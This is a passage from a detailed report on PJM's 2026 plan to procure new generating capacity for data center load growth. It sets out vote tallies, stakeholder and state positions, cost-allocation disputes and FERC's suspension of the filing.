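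How much that protection would have been worth depends on how often PJM used the service. Suppose new capacity costs $555 per megawatt-day, the auction price is $325, and a 300-megawatt data center would pay the auction price either way. Bringing new capacity would then cost an extra:

300 MW × ($555 − $325) × 365 = $25.2 million a year

If the contract prevented 10 hours of cuts a year, the data center would keep 3,000 megawatt-hours that it would otherwise have lost:

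| Hours of cuts avoided per year | Electricity kept | Extra cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 MWh | $8,400 |
| 100 | 30,000 MWh | $840 |

Fuel for a diesel generator typically costs a few hundred dollars per megawatt-hour, so a data center that already had enough generators, and permits to run them, might have accepted the cuts instead of paying for new capacity, even under PJM's plan. A site without full backup would have had a stronger incentive to pay for new capacity, because a cut would leave expensive computer chips idle.

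The rejection therefore removed an incentive that may have been weak for some of the best-equipped data centers. It matters more for other data centers and for households, because new data centers that bring no new supply now share the risk of a shortage with everyone else.

A data center still has several other reasons to sign a contract, such as stable power costs. The contract can also still reduce the amount PJM buys through the backstop, because PJM filed the backstop rules separately and they do not depend on the interim service. But the whole area shares that benefit, so the data center may see little of it unless the state assigns it a share of the backstop charge.

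PJM's August filing lists 38 data center companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that have joined the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay its full cost. Breaking the pledge could embarrass a company at a time when many communities object to data centers.

The faster connection track for new plants also remains available. Data Center Frontier reports that FERC approved it in June and PJM began accepting applications on July 31. Each plant must provide at least 250 accredited megawatts, have the support of a state siting authority and be able to open within three years. A gas plant would need a maximum output of about 320 megawatts to qualify, which is more than many single data centers require.

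States could restore some of the lost incentive by requiring data centers that bring no new supply to accept power cuts as a condition of retail service. PJM had offered to help draft model rates, and its filing mentions planned workshops led by Virginia's utility regulator. But if each state set different rules, developers could look for the most lenient state, while a shortage would still affect the whole region.

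### One study for data centers and power plants

On November 16, PJM also proposed changing how large loads connect. It would study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

The proposal stems from an order that FERC (2026) issued on June 18, after companies and other participants complained that grid operators were not connecting large loads efficiently. According to the law firm White & Case, the operators had 60 days to defend their existing rules or propose new ones. PJM asked for more time on a related order about data centers beside power plants so it could prepare the two sets of rules together (FERC, 2026).

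Data centers and power plants now apply separately to connect to the grid. Suppose one company plans a 500-megawatt data center and another plans a 500-megawatt plant nearby. If PJM studied each project alone, it might conclude that the data center needs a new line to bring power in and that the plant needs one to carry power out. If PJM studied them together, it might find that the plant could serve the data center over existing lines for most of the year. The two companies would also learn their connection costs at about the same time, which would make it easier to agree on a contract.

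A joint study would not replace the interim service, however. It would show whether the grid could carry power to a data center, but the region could still have too few plants to supply it. PJM does not appear to have filed a replacement for the rejected rules by early December. Howland reported that other grid operators included bring-your-own-capacity rules and flexible demand in their November proposals. PJM may learn from FERC's decisions on those proposals what kind of replacement FERC would accept.

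## How did generators, utilities and data center companies respond?

PJM's members voted down its version of the backstop procurement on June 30, 2026, and endorsed one that utilities and data center companies had written together. Several developers of new plants supported PJM's version, which offered them a buyer for up to 15 years. Owners of existing plants were divided on it, and most utilities opposed it.

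### The votes of June 30

PJM's *Members Committee Two Hundred Eighty-fourth Meeting* (2026) lists the 13 plans members considered for the backstop and the 11 for connect and manage, along with their sponsors. Only the joint plan from the utilities and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, passed. *PJM Bulletin*, a newsletter from the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United, describes the votes as non-binding. The votes informed the board, which could file a different plan with FERC.

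Members vote in five sectors that count equally, however many companies each contains. PJM divides the yes votes in each sector by the yes and no votes together, then adds the five results. A plan needs two thirds of the maximum, or about 3.33 out of 5. The sum for PJM's own backstop plan was:

0/17 + 3/10 + 8/15 + 2/17 + 6/11 = 1.496

The table shows yes and no votes from PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026), which PJM published separately for each plan. MN8 is a solar and storage company, and American Municipal Power supplies power to municipal utilities.

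| Sector | PJM's backstop plan | MN8's backstop plan | Market monitor's connect-and-manage plan | American Municipal Power's connect-and-manage plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use customers | 0–17 | 0–17 | 16–1 | 16–1 |
| Transmission owners | 3–7 | 1–7 | 0–9 | 0–8 |
| Generation owners | 8–7 | 5–6 | 2–13 | 2–11 |
| Electric distributors | 2–15 | 1–17 | 11–5 | 14–4 |
| Other suppliers | 6–5 | 8–4 | – | – |
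| Score out of 5 | 1.496 | 1.302 | Failed | Failed |

The customers who voted were mostly consumer advocates and industrial companies. Without any support from them, PJM's plan would have needed an average of 83% support in the other four sectors. PJM's board said the joint plan won more than two thirds of the weighted vote.

Only 82 of the 526 eligible companies attended. The "other suppliers" sector, which includes power traders and companies that pay customers to cut their power use, had 16 of its 326 members present. With turnout this low, a handful of companies could change a sector's result.

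Customers and most electric distributors supported the connect and manage plans from the market monitor and American Municipal Power, but no transmission owner did. Both plans would have scored below 3 even if the other suppliers had supported them unanimously.

PJM's staff had by then replaced the compulsory power cuts in their connect-and-manage plan with a registry of large loads, which states could use to set their own rules. They did so partly because many members doubted PJM's authority over retail customers. The research firm ClearView thought most members supported this version, Utility Dive reported, but it also failed. Generation owners voted 11 to 3 for it and transmission owners voted 8 to 2 against it, according to PJM (2026). The board restored the compulsory cuts in July, and FERC rejected them in October, partly over the same question of authority.

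### The joint plan from utilities and data center companies

The utilities behind the joint plan were Buckeye Power, Dominion, Duke, Duquesne Light, East Kentucky Power Cooperative, Exelon, Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, PPL and Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative. They had at least as much to gain from it as the large data center companies, though *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions* (Aton, 2026) described it as a plan pushed by those companies' industry group.

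Load-serving entities, and possibly data centers, would have told PJM how much capacity they wanted. PJM would have bought that amount in a one-time auction, and the load-serving entities would have billed their large-load customers. Data center companies would have paid for supply they had requested, and utilities would have been less likely to owe charges that no customer had agreed to pay.

The plan kept the matchmaking process and added a rule to keep new plants reasonably close to the data centers they would supply. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had proposed its own plan, praised PJM's plan for sparing the public the cost of power plants for data centers.

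PJM's board rejected the plan because load-serving entities might not request enough power to cover the 6,831-megawatt shortage. If they had requested 3,000 megawatts, PJM would have bought only that amount, leaving 3,831 megawatts uncovered.

The board had good reason to worry, because new capacity protects everyone on the grid, including data centers that don't sign up for any. The threat of losing power first might have persuaded more of them to sign up, but FERC's October decision removed that threat. One clear advantage of the joint plan was that it would have tested which data center projects were firm enough for someone to commit money, while PJM relied on a forecast that utilities have since lowered.

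### Owners of existing plants

Owners of existing plants can't sell their current capacity through the backstop, but the backstop could lower the price they receive in the yearly auctions. PJM would require the new plants to offer their capacity there at $0. If the extra supply eventually pushed the price from the $325 cap to the $175 floor, the owner of 1,000 accredited megawatts would lose:

1,000 MW × ($325 − $175) × 365 = $54.8 million a year

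The contracts for differences would protect new plants, but not existing ones, from a fall in the capacity price. This would put existing plants at a disadvantage only if PJM buys enough supply to end the shortage. While the region remains well short of capacity, the price is likely to stay at the cap.

Three owners of existing plants, Constellation, Vistra and Earthrise, proposed their own backstop plan, but it failed. Constellation voted against PJM's plan and Vistra's subsidiary Dynegy abstained, but Talen, which owns most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, voted for it. The companies' reasons aren't in the voting records, and a company that owns existing plants may also want to build new ones.

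PJM never agreed to count existing capacity as new. In comments PJM (2026) collected in February, one participant warned against "shell games" that would raise costs without adding supply. Owners can still offer capacity they add to existing plants. A nuclear plant that added 50 megawatts would gain about 48 accredited megawatts, worth $7 million a year at $400 per megawatt-day. A new reactor would be very unlikely to meet the June 2032 deadline.

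### Developers of new plants

Developers stand to gain the most from the purchase, and several supported PJM's plan. The gas plant developer Competitive Power Ventures voted for it, as did Invenergy, EDP Renewables, Engie, Brookfield and the solar developer Geenex. LS Power, REV Renewables, Middle River Power and Geronimo Power jointly proposed an alternative, which failed.

PJM had already met two of developers' main needs in May, when it fixed the contract period at 15 years and moved the deadline from 2031 to 2032. It also asked sellers for collateral that rises with their offer price. Under the June plan, an offer at $555 required about $121,500 per accredited megawatt, and the minimum for any offer was $21,900 per accredited megawatt.

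The American Clean Power Association conditionally supported the April plan in comments published by PJM. It objected that sellers would bear all the risk of accreditation changes for up to 15 years, but PJM kept that rule.

The association also wanted PJM to change how it treats projects that use spare room on an existing grid connection. Suppose a 200-megawatt solar farm has a 200-megawatt connection, which is idle on winter evenings. The owner could add a 100-megawatt battery that uses the connection after dark. At PJM's rating for four-hour batteries, the battery could provide up to 59 accredited megawatts. But it would not qualify, because PJM requires a new project to increase the site's maximum output to the grid.

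NRDC's *PJM Plan Would Improve Grid Reliability, but Not Electricity Prices* made the same objection after the July filing, calling such storage one of the fastest ways to add capacity. The objection is strong because PJM ranks early projects first but excludes some that could be among the earliest.

Glen Thomas, whose group of power producers had a different priority, wrote in June that projects totaling another 220 gigawatts had just entered PJM's latest round of connection studies, and that developers needed more transmission as well as contracts with data centers. The backstop would pay for capacity but would not by itself speed up power line construction.

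Companies that reduce demand also wanted a larger role. Base Power Company, which installs home batteries, argued in its *Reliability Backstop Procurement (RBP) Proposal* that PJM encouraged data centers to contract with power plants but gave them no similar way to pay for lower demand elsewhere. It wanted utilities to submit plans for cutting peak demand so that PJM would lower their demand forecasts and credit the data centers that paid for the cuts. PJM's July plan partly met this request by exempting areas with state programs that cut peak demand.

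### Utilities

Utilities did not want to owe PJM money that they might be unable to collect from data centers. In a May poll by PJM (2026), 61% of participants could support charging electric distributors, 67% load-serving entities, and only 39% transmission owners. Later that month, PJM switched its plan from charging distributors to charging load-serving entities. That helped utilities whose customers buy power from other companies, but many utilities also supply power themselves and would still receive a bill.

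Of the nine utility groups that sponsored the joint plan, only Dominion also voted for PJM's plan. Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative abstained, and the other seven voted against it. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which was not a sponsor, also voted against PJM's plan. It would have paid about 19% of the backstop charge under the July formula.

The plan also affects utilities differently depending on whether they can build power plants. PJM subtracts from its target any new plants in a utility's state-approved plan, so a utility that builds can reduce its area's share of the bill. PJM's voting records list no generating capacity for Exelon, Duquesne Light or PPL's Pennsylvania utility. They would have to rely on contracts or PJM's purchase. This gives such utilities another argument for owning plants again, but states would have to decide whether to let them.

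The October amendments eased some of these concerns. The consultancy ICF concluded that they reduce utilities' risks, Howland reported.

### Retail suppliers

In states where customers can choose their electricity supplier, contracts often last only a few years, while the backstop charge would continue until 2043. A supplier with a 100-megawatt obligation would owe $8.4 million a year at $230 per megawatt-day. If its data center customer left, the supplier would keep the obligation at least until the new supplier posted collateral.

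Fixed-price contracts carry a further risk. If a supplier's share of the charge rose, it might not be able to pass on the increase until the contract ended. The supplier could add a clause allowing it to pass on such increases to new contracts, but probably not to those it had already signed.

NRG, which sells electricity to retail customers and owns power plants, voted against PJM's plan, and Shell Energy abstained. At the time of the vote, the plan relied mainly on PJM's existing credit rules to manage buyers' collateral. The July filing introduced a much stricter collateral rule.

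### Data center companies

Data center companies want power that PJM won't cut first in a shortage. They also don't want to pay for other companies' canceled projects, which some might have to do under PJM's July plan. Under the joint plan, a company's costs would have depended more on what it requested, but someone would still have had to pay if a subscriber went bankrupt.

Amazon voted against PJM's backstop plan. It was one of the companies behind an earlier proposal that PJM's board had recommended studying in January. The Data Center Coalition unsuccessfully proposed its own connect-and-manage rules. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large business customers, took no position on the backstop when PJM asked for comments in the spring.

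A voluntary purchase would also have tested whether companies kept the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which they could have done by signing up or finding their own supply. They would have had less to lose by waiting than under PJM's plan, which would buy supply and charge for it whether or not they signed up.

### Which objections changed the plan

In July, PJM's board adopted the joint plan's $555 limit on the average price. The American Public Power Association says this average is weighted by megawatts. The table shows how PJM responded to the main objections.

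| Objection | Who raised it | PJM's response |
|---|---|---|
| PJM should not bill electric distributors | 39% of participants in the May poll | Accepted in May |
| The price limit should apply to the average offer | Utilities and Data Center Coalition | Accepted in July |
| Some distributors can't pass the charge on to large loads | Participants in the consultation | Narrow opt-out added in July, dropped in October |
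| PJM should buy only what buyers request | Utilities and Data Center Coalition | Rejected because sign-ups might not cover the shortage |
| New plants should be near the demand | Utilities, Data Center Coalition and NRDC | Rejected because PJM has no estimates of local import limits for 15 years ahead |
| Batteries sharing an existing connection should qualify | American Clean Power Association and NRDC | Rejected |
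| Sellers should not carry all the accreditation risk | American Clean Power Association | Rejected |
| Private contracts should come before PJM's purchase | Nearly all members, according to Advanced Energy United | Rejected in May because waiting would increase the risk of shortages |

FERC's suspension has largely given members what they wanted on the last point, because it leaves more time for private talks before PJM buys.

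### Exelon's complaint about the yearly auction

On November 3, Exelon asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" capacity auction, according to Howland (2026), in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. A prompt auction is typically held months before the delivery year, instead of the three years PJM normally aims for. Exelon owns the local utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, whose customers pay when PJM overestimates demand.

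A later auction would use a better demand forecast. A prompt auction for 2027/2028, held in early 2027, could have used the lower forecast that PJM issued after the actual auction. PJM would also have known which data centers were already running or nearly finished.

A prompt auction, held only a few months before the year it covers, would leave far too little time to build a power plant. The developer of a gas plant that takes 44 months to build would have to commit most of the money before any auction had set a price for the plant's first year. Some developers might build anyway if they expected high prices, but lenders would probably rely even more on long-term contracts. A prompt auction would therefore make private contracts, utility-owned plants or purchases like the backstop more important.

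The backstop contracts could still work under a prompt auction. PJM's June plan requires the selected plants to stay in its capacity market even if the auction rules change, and a contract for differences can use the price from a prompt auction just as well.

However, any later purchase would be harder to plan. PJM took its 6.8-gigawatt target from an auction held 23 months before the delivery year. A prompt auction would reveal a shortage too late to build most new plants, so PJM would have to base the target on a long-range demand forecast. That would carry the same risk of counting data centers that never open.

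## How did states and consumer advocates respond?

The governors of all 13 PJM states asked for the backstop procurement, but PJM can bill only load-serving entities, so the states have to decide which customers pay. Governors and state regulators wanted PJM to assign the cost to data centers as directly as it could, while PJM wanted the states to write retail rules quickly. In his May reminder to the governors, PJM's chief executive, David Mills, said unclear rules could endanger the procurement because they might provoke protests at FERC or keep companies from taking part (PJM).

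### What the governors wanted

On April 9, the day before PJM published its proposal, a group of governors including those of Pennsylvania, Virginia, Maryland and Illinois sent PJM their conditions. The PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) preferred that PJM charge new data centers directly or, as a second choice, charge only the load-serving entities that serve them. The governors made an exception for states like Virginia, where utilities own power plants and regulators may already have a separate rate for large customers.

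They also wanted PJM to take new data centers out of the yearly auction, starting with the one for 2028/2029, and to protect other customers if a data center defaulted or PJM bought too much. PJM did neither in time for the July auction.

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told PJM's annual meeting on May 11 that data centers must "pay their own way", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Governor Says Data Centers Must Cover PJM Grid Upgrades* (2026). He also wanted PJM to hold the purchase in September and offer 15 years of price certainty, Advanced Energy United reported. These demands were in tension, because an early purchase left states less time to create the rates that would make data centers pay.

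The governors objected most strongly in June, when PJM's staff dropped compulsory power cuts for data centers without new supply. In a June 24 letter, the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) urged PJM to restore the cuts across the region. The governors argued that giving up the policy merely because someone might sue would teach others to threaten lawsuits to get their way. The letter lists nine states and the District of Columbia as signatories, but not Ohio, where AEP Ohio had the largest share of the backstop charge under the July formula.

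### State commissions wanted a regional rule

The state utility commissions, which set retail rates, were less eager for an early purchase. In April, their joint organization, OPSI, unanimously supported PJM's original plan for six months of matchmaking before any central procurement. OPSI's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Feedback* (2026) argues that during those months, private contracts would shrink the purchase and show which data centers still lacked supply, while states could prepare their rates. Less than four weeks later, PJM moved the purchase up to September. FERC's suspension has since restored most of the time the commissions wanted.

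Most commissions agreed with the governors on compulsory cuts. OPSI (2026) told PJM's board on June 30 that leaving the matter to states could produce "14 different responses". Data centers might then choose the state where they were least likely to lose power and had the fewest obligations to bring new supply. The commissions wanted PJM to tell each distributor how many megawatts to cut, and states to decide the order in which customers would be cut.

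PJM's August filing closely followed that division of labor. FERC rejected it in October, partly because it intruded on state authority, even though 12 of the 14 commissions had supported the June statement. Their support could not give PJM legal authority it lacked. The other two commissions, those of Virginia and West Virginia, abstained. Virginia has more data centers than any other state in the region.

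### Which state measures could make data centers pay

States can set rates that charge data centers for the wires that serve them, for their power supply, or for both. The backstop charge is a supply cost. In Virginia, Dominion generally provides both the wires and the power, so state regulators can set one rate that covers both. In much of the rest of the region, customers can choose a separate supplier, and a rate that covers only the local utility's wires does not include the backstop charge.

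The table compares important measures from six states:

| State | Measure | Could it assign the backstop charge to data centers? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A separate Dominion rate from 2027 for customers of at least 25 MW, with 14-year contracts and minimum payments | Yes, if regulators include the charge in that rate |
| Ohio | An AEP Ohio rate that makes new data centers above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the demand they request, for up to 12 years | No, it covers wires |
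| Maryland | A 2025 law that requires special rates for loads of at least 100 MW and speeds up approval of new plants | Only if regulators extend the rates to supply costs |
| New Jersey | A 2026 law under which the state will shift data center costs and risks, and a law to cut peak demand | Possibly, depending on the detailed rules |
| Pennsylvania | A model rate for large loads, which the state commission proposed in November 2025 as guidance for utilities | Not by itself |
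| Illinois | A 2026 law to add 3 gigawatts of batteries by 2030 | No, customers in general pay for the batteries |

Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved the Dominion rate in November 2025. Large customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60% of the generation, even if they use less. This gives Virginia a way to collect from a data center that never reaches its planned size. But the rate does not apply to customers of the Northern Virginia and Rappahannock cooperatives, which together had more than a quarter of the backstop charge under the July formula. And a 14-year contract that starts in 2027 would end in 2041, two years before the last backstop payments.

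Ohio's minimum payments discourage speculative projects, which should make AEP Ohio's forecasts more reliable. The payments would not cover the backstop charge if a project failed, so the state would need another rule to make the developer pay it.

Not every state can simply write a new supply rate. New Jersey's 1999 electricity law bars the Board of Public Utilities, the state regulator, from setting competitive suppliers' prices, Lahvis and colleagues explain. Customers who don't choose a supplier receive power from companies that win a state-supervised auction. If PJM spread the backstop charge over every supplier in an area, those companies would pay part of it and probably raise their next offers. The regulator could avoid this by having the local utility report obligations only for suppliers that serve new data centers, or by putting a separate charge on the data centers' utility bills.

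The regulator's staff had told PJM in February that they preferred to charge data centers directly (PJM). New Jersey's law on peak demand, by contrast, could exempt an area from the backstop charge under PJM's rules, but it does not determine who pays if a charge remains.

#### State-backed plants and utility-owned plants

States could also arrange for new supply themselves, and PJM would subtract some of it from the target. Virginia has an advantage because Dominion can build plants under a state-approved plan and recover their cost from its customers. Ohio, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that generally bars local utilities from owning power plants.

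Long state-backed contracts carry a legal risk. Lahvis and colleagues recount that New Jersey once tried to secure new plants with such contracts, until a federal court decision ended the program. In 2016, the US Supreme Court struck down a similar program in Maryland, which guaranteed a new plant a fixed price in place of the auction price. The court found that Maryland had interfered with wholesale rates, which FERC regulates.

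PJM's contracts for differences work similarly, but PJM has asked FERC to approve them. States can still support new plants if they don't tie the payments to the plants' sales in PJM's auction. States also control most siting and permits, so PJM needs their cooperation even for plants it selects. PJM (2026) made that point in a February reply to the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey.

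### The legislators' objections

State legislators from across the region formed their own group in 2025. Of the 56 people who signed their June 9 letter, 24 were from Maryland and only one was from Virginia, so the letter does not represent the region's legislatures evenly.

The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026) wanted PJM to buy only for utilities and data centers that volunteered and accepted all the risk. The legislators argued that under PJM's plan, the public would be the payer of last resort if a forecast proved wrong. Their demand resembled the joint plan that utilities and data center companies put to a vote three weeks later. Under either approach, too few buyers might volunteer.

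They asked PJM to wait until December, when developers would have better estimates of their connection costs. They also wanted to know who would pay for new power lines if PJM chose a plant in Ohio to supply a data center in Virginia. Developers would pay for upgrades identified in their own connection studies, but PJM could spread the cost of other lines more widely through its regional planning, so customers could face high costs even if the plant itself was cheap.

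Maryland delegate Lorig Charkoudian (2026) asked PJM to cut data centers' power before declaring an emergency, so that their backup generators would have to meet the stricter pollution limits for non-emergency use. She also wanted PJM to request federal emergency orders only for data centers built before the new policies. She argued that if running generators were cheap and easy, data centers would do that instead of paying for new supply.

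#### The July letter and PJM's reply

On July 31, four days after the board's final decision, Maryland senator Fry Hester (2026) sent PJM four demands on the group's behalf. The legislators wanted PJM to adopt them as a package. Mills (2026) replied on August 10 that PJM's filings addressed their concerns.

| What the legislators asked for | What PJM replied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
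| Remove all large loads from the yearly auction until they bring new capacity, effective immediately | PJM would remove only growth beyond the 2028/2029 forecast, starting with the auction for 2029/2030 | The change can't take effect because FERC rejected the rules it depended on |
| Cut power to large loads without new supply before other customers | The interim service would do this for new loads above 50 MW, but states had to set the order for individual customers | FERC rejected the service |
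| Do not buy capacity for large loads on behalf of other customers | PJM would go ahead with the purchase, and states could decide who paid | FERC suspended the purchase, and PJM amended the plan |
| Respect state policies | PJM would lower its target for state-approved plants and programs that cut peak demand, and accept many types of new supply | PJM kept the exemption for peak-demand programs in its October amendments |

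PJM's answer to the first demand would have kept about 9,000 megawatts of forecast large-load growth in future auctions, even though PJM planned to supply that growth through the backstop. Mills argued that PJM could not rerun past auctions without breaking with precedent. That explains why PJM did not change the July result, but not why it wanted to keep the same data centers in later auctions.

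PJM effectively refused the legislators' third demand, which was to confirm that existing customers would not bear the cost. Mills could only point to what states might do. His answer to the fourth was the strongest, because PJM had changed its plan to accommodate New Jersey's law.

### Consumer advocates asked for better bills

Consumer advocates objected early on that PJM would have to judge which data centers planned to bring their own supply. In comments on PJM's March design, the Joint Consumer Advocates preferred that buyers submit bids, which would make companies reveal their plans by committing money.

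A June letter from Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, the Citizens Utility Board of Illinois and a group of PJM's industrial customers took a more practical approach. PJM ICC, PA OCA and IL CUB's *Positioning States for Success in Retail Cost Allocation* (2026) accepts that states may have to assign the cost, but argues that they can't do so without information only PJM can bring together. The groups asked for two things:

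- A record of every large load behind an area's share of the purchase, with its supplier, size, contract status, financial commitment and any new capacity it brings.
- A separate line for backstop charges on PJM's bills, with a subaccount for each large load.

Suppose a supplier owes the backstop charge for 100 megawatts, 60 for one data center and 40 for another. At $230 per megawatt-day, its bill would be $23,000 a day. With subaccounts, the supplier and the state could see that $13,800 of that was for the first data center and $9,200 for the second. If one of them canceled, regulators could also see how much of the charge had moved to other customers.

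The proposal would not make anyone pay, and the groups conceded that changing billing systems would cost customers money. But it does not require building a power plant or deciding whose electricity to cut. FERC has approved PJM's large-load registry, which provides much of the information the groups wanted. The billing changes would be a useful addition, especially in states where many suppliers serve the same area.

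### The market monitor's alternative

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objected to the basic structure of the purchase. It argued in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) that the most important test of any plan is who bears the cost and risk of serving data centers. The monitor said PJM's plan fails that test because other customers could pay if a data center or a new plant failed to appear.

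Under the monitor's preferred plan, load-serving entities would require each new data center to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant. Those without a contract could bid for capacity in a separate auction. The auction would include data centers with expected demand of at least 5 megawatts, while PJM's threshold for large loads is 50 megawatts. It would use the data centers' bids instead of a forecast. A computer program would pair the successful buyers and sellers, and each pair would sign a standard 15-year contract. Data centers that neither signed a contract nor took part in the auction could have their power cut in a shortage.

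If a data center went bankrupt, the plant's owner would bear the loss, not PJM or other customers. This would protect households better than PJM's plan would. But smaller data center companies with weak credit might struggle to find a plant, as they might in the matchmaking process.

The monitor would also treat a plant's electricity revenue differently. Suppose a plant needs $700 per megawatt-day and is expected to earn $300 of that from selling electricity, after fuel costs. The data center would pay the other $400. If expected electricity earnings fell to $200 the next year, the data center would pay $500. Under PJM's plan, the capacity price would stay the same and the plant's owner would lose the $100. The monitor's version reduces the guesswork for developers but makes the data center's bill less predictable.

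Its rules for new supply are much stricter than PJM's. The plant would have to be in the same part of the grid as the data center and match its demand hour by hour when available, so a solar farm would need batteries. Upgrades to existing plants, recently closed plants and demand reductions would not qualify. These limits would ensure that the money paid for new plants, but they would exclude some of the supply that could arrive soonest, which is a serious drawback because the shortage begins within two years.

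PJM gave a noncommittal public response to the monitor's earlier call for a separate data center auction. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, told Utility Dive that PJM was grateful for the analysis and that discussions with members would lead to one or more proposals. PJM later proposed leaving further data center growth out of future auctions, a limited version of one of the monitor's ideas.

The monitor believed its plan avoided the conflict between federal and state authority because it placed the duty on load-serving entities, which already have obligations under PJM's rules. There is reason to doubt this, because in October FERC rejected PJM rules that also relied on load-serving entities to secure new capacity for data centers.

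### Threats to leave PJM and demands for more influence

During the earlier dispute over capacity prices, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro raised the possibility of his state leaving PJM. He softened his position after PJM agreed to the price cap, according to Energy Central. The threat matters because Pennsylvania produces more electricity than it uses, so its departure could tighten supply in the other states.

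The backstop would make leaving PJM harder. Transmission owners and load-serving entities, not states, would have to withdraw, and PJM's plan would still require them to pay their share of the charges. A state that objected to the purchase would therefore have more leverage before PJM signed the 15-year commitments than afterward.

Pennsylvania state senator Gene Yaw wanted to change PJM's market instead. In a May letter, Yaw (2026) supported letting reliability standards differ by area and tying costs more closely to the places that cause them. Areas with plenty of supply might then pay less for shortages elsewhere. This approach would suit a state with many power plants better than one with many data centers, and would be hard to combine with a backstop that treats capacity as equally useful across the region.

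Other state officials wanted more influence within PJM. The governors wrote in June that PJM could not give states new duties while resisting the formal role states have in other regional grid organizations. A speaker quoted by S&P Global argued that residents blame their state governments for outages and higher bills because most have never heard of PJM. Ninety-eight legislators from 10 states asked FERC on July 20 for a meaningful role in PJM's decisions, as NCEL's *Lawmakers Call on FERC to Ensure States Can Engage Meaningfully* (2026) announced. They also wanted better access to information, according to NCEL's *Comments of the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators* (2026).

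FERC Chairman Laura Swett increased the pressure that month by warning that FERC would impose reforms if PJM did not adopt changes by September (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*).

State commissions want the right to file changes to PJM's rules, which would matter more under a 15-year commitment than under a one-year auction. Customers could be paying until 2043, long after most of the governors who requested the purchase have left office. If data centers moved or never opened, states could use that right to propose a fairer division of the bill. Power plant developers would have little reason to object as long as their own payments stayed the same, but letting states reopen those payments would make new plants harder to finance.

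## What did federal regulators decide, and where does the plan stand?

FERC accepted PJM's backstop filing on September 29, 2026, but suspended it for five months, which stopped PJM from taking offers the next day. It also opened a written hearing on how to divide the cost, what transmission owners would owe if they left PJM, and how much collateral buyers had to post. PJM filed amended rules on October 29. FERC does not appear to have ruled on them by early December.

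### A timetable with one day to spare

PJM had filed the original rules on July 31, in FERC docket ER26-3380, so the legally required 60-day notice period ended on September 29. In an August presentation, PJM (2026) scheduled its other preparations around that date. Bidders would attend training on September 14. On September 24, a members' committee would first see the detailed manual and endorse it the same day. PJM expected FERC's order on September 29 and planned to open the offer window the next day.

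With such a tight schedule, any delay at FERC would postpone the purchase. When the purchase was postponed, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, criticized a "mess" at PJM, Howland reported. In April, she had also objected to PJM's original date of March 2027, which FERC's order has now restored.

PJM and FERC share responsibility for this. FERC chose the longest suspension the law allows, but PJM left no time for a second round, even though the weakness in its plan was well known. In May, Jefferies analysts had said it was unclear how PJM would charge only the large data center companies and not existing customers, according to Utility Dive.

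Swett's criticism is also part of a wider dispute about how PJM makes decisions. "We simply cannot have a market that falls short," she says on FERC's page about the proceeding on PJM's governance. After its July conference on the subject, FERC collected written comments until August 20 and offered the participants its dispute resolution service. Governance reforms might help PJM file new rules faster, but they would not settle who pays for the backstop.

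### What acceptance with suspension means

FERC let the rules take effect after a delay but put off deciding whether the disputed parts were reasonable. If FERC had approved the rules outright, they would have stayed in force unless it later found them unreasonable in a section 206 case. If it had rejected them, they would never have taken effect, and PJM would have had to file new ones.

| | Approval | Acceptance with suspension | Rejection |
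|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule takes effect | On the date FERC approves | When the suspension ends | Never |
| Has FERC found it reasonable? | Yes | Not yet, for the parts under review | No |
| Can FERC revise early charges? | Normally not | Yes, it can order refunds | There are no charges |
| Example from PJM in 2026 | Faster connection track for new plants | Backstop procurement | Power cuts for data centers without new supply |

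Five months from September 29 takes the suspension to the end of February 2027, which explains why PJM wants to start on March 1.

PJM Inside Lines describes the filing as "largely accepted", while Howland reported that FERC had only partially approved it. Both descriptions are fair. The hearing did not cover most of the rules, including the eligibility rules for plants, PJM's method for ranking their offers, the $555 limit on the average price and the contracts for differences. But PJM could not use any of them until the suspension ended.

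The order was a setback for the consumer advocates who had asked FERC to reject the filing or impose conditions. They had objected to the price limit, the fixed 2043 end date and PJM's decision to ignore location, but none of these was among the three hearing topics.

Opponents of a FERC order have 30 days to ask for a rehearing, and can then go to a federal appeals court. If FERC does not answer the request within 30 days, opponents can treat it as denied. FERC clarified its procedures for such cases in a November 19 order, according to Troutman Energy Report. Developers and their lenders have to consider the risk that a successful appeal could change the rules after PJM had chosen plants.

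### Three questions about the buyers

The hearing topics all concern the companies that would pay for the new plants. None affects which plants PJM selects or what it promises to pay them. Howland reported that FERC had focused on cost allocation, and PJM's July terms suggest why each topic was contentious. The cost shares relied partly on data centers without firm commitments. The exit rule would have charged transmission owners for costs that load-serving entities owed, although in states with retail competition, transmission owners may not control the companies that supply the power. Buyers would have had to post about 12 times as much collateral as sellers.

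In a written hearing, the parties submit their arguments and evidence on paper, and FERC decides without a trial. This is usually faster than a hearing before a judge, but it has no sixty-day deadline.

FERC also opened a section 206 proceeding in case the hearing leads to changes, because it has little power to rewrite a section 205 proposal. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute over PJM's auction that FERC could suggest minor changes to such a proposal but could not replace it with an essentially different one. Under section 206, FERC can write the replacement itself.

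FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal under section 205. This would let PJM write the new rules itself and get a decision much sooner, and would spare FERC from designing a way to divide the cost among dozens of utilities and suppliers.

### Could PJM have bought first and settled the bill later?

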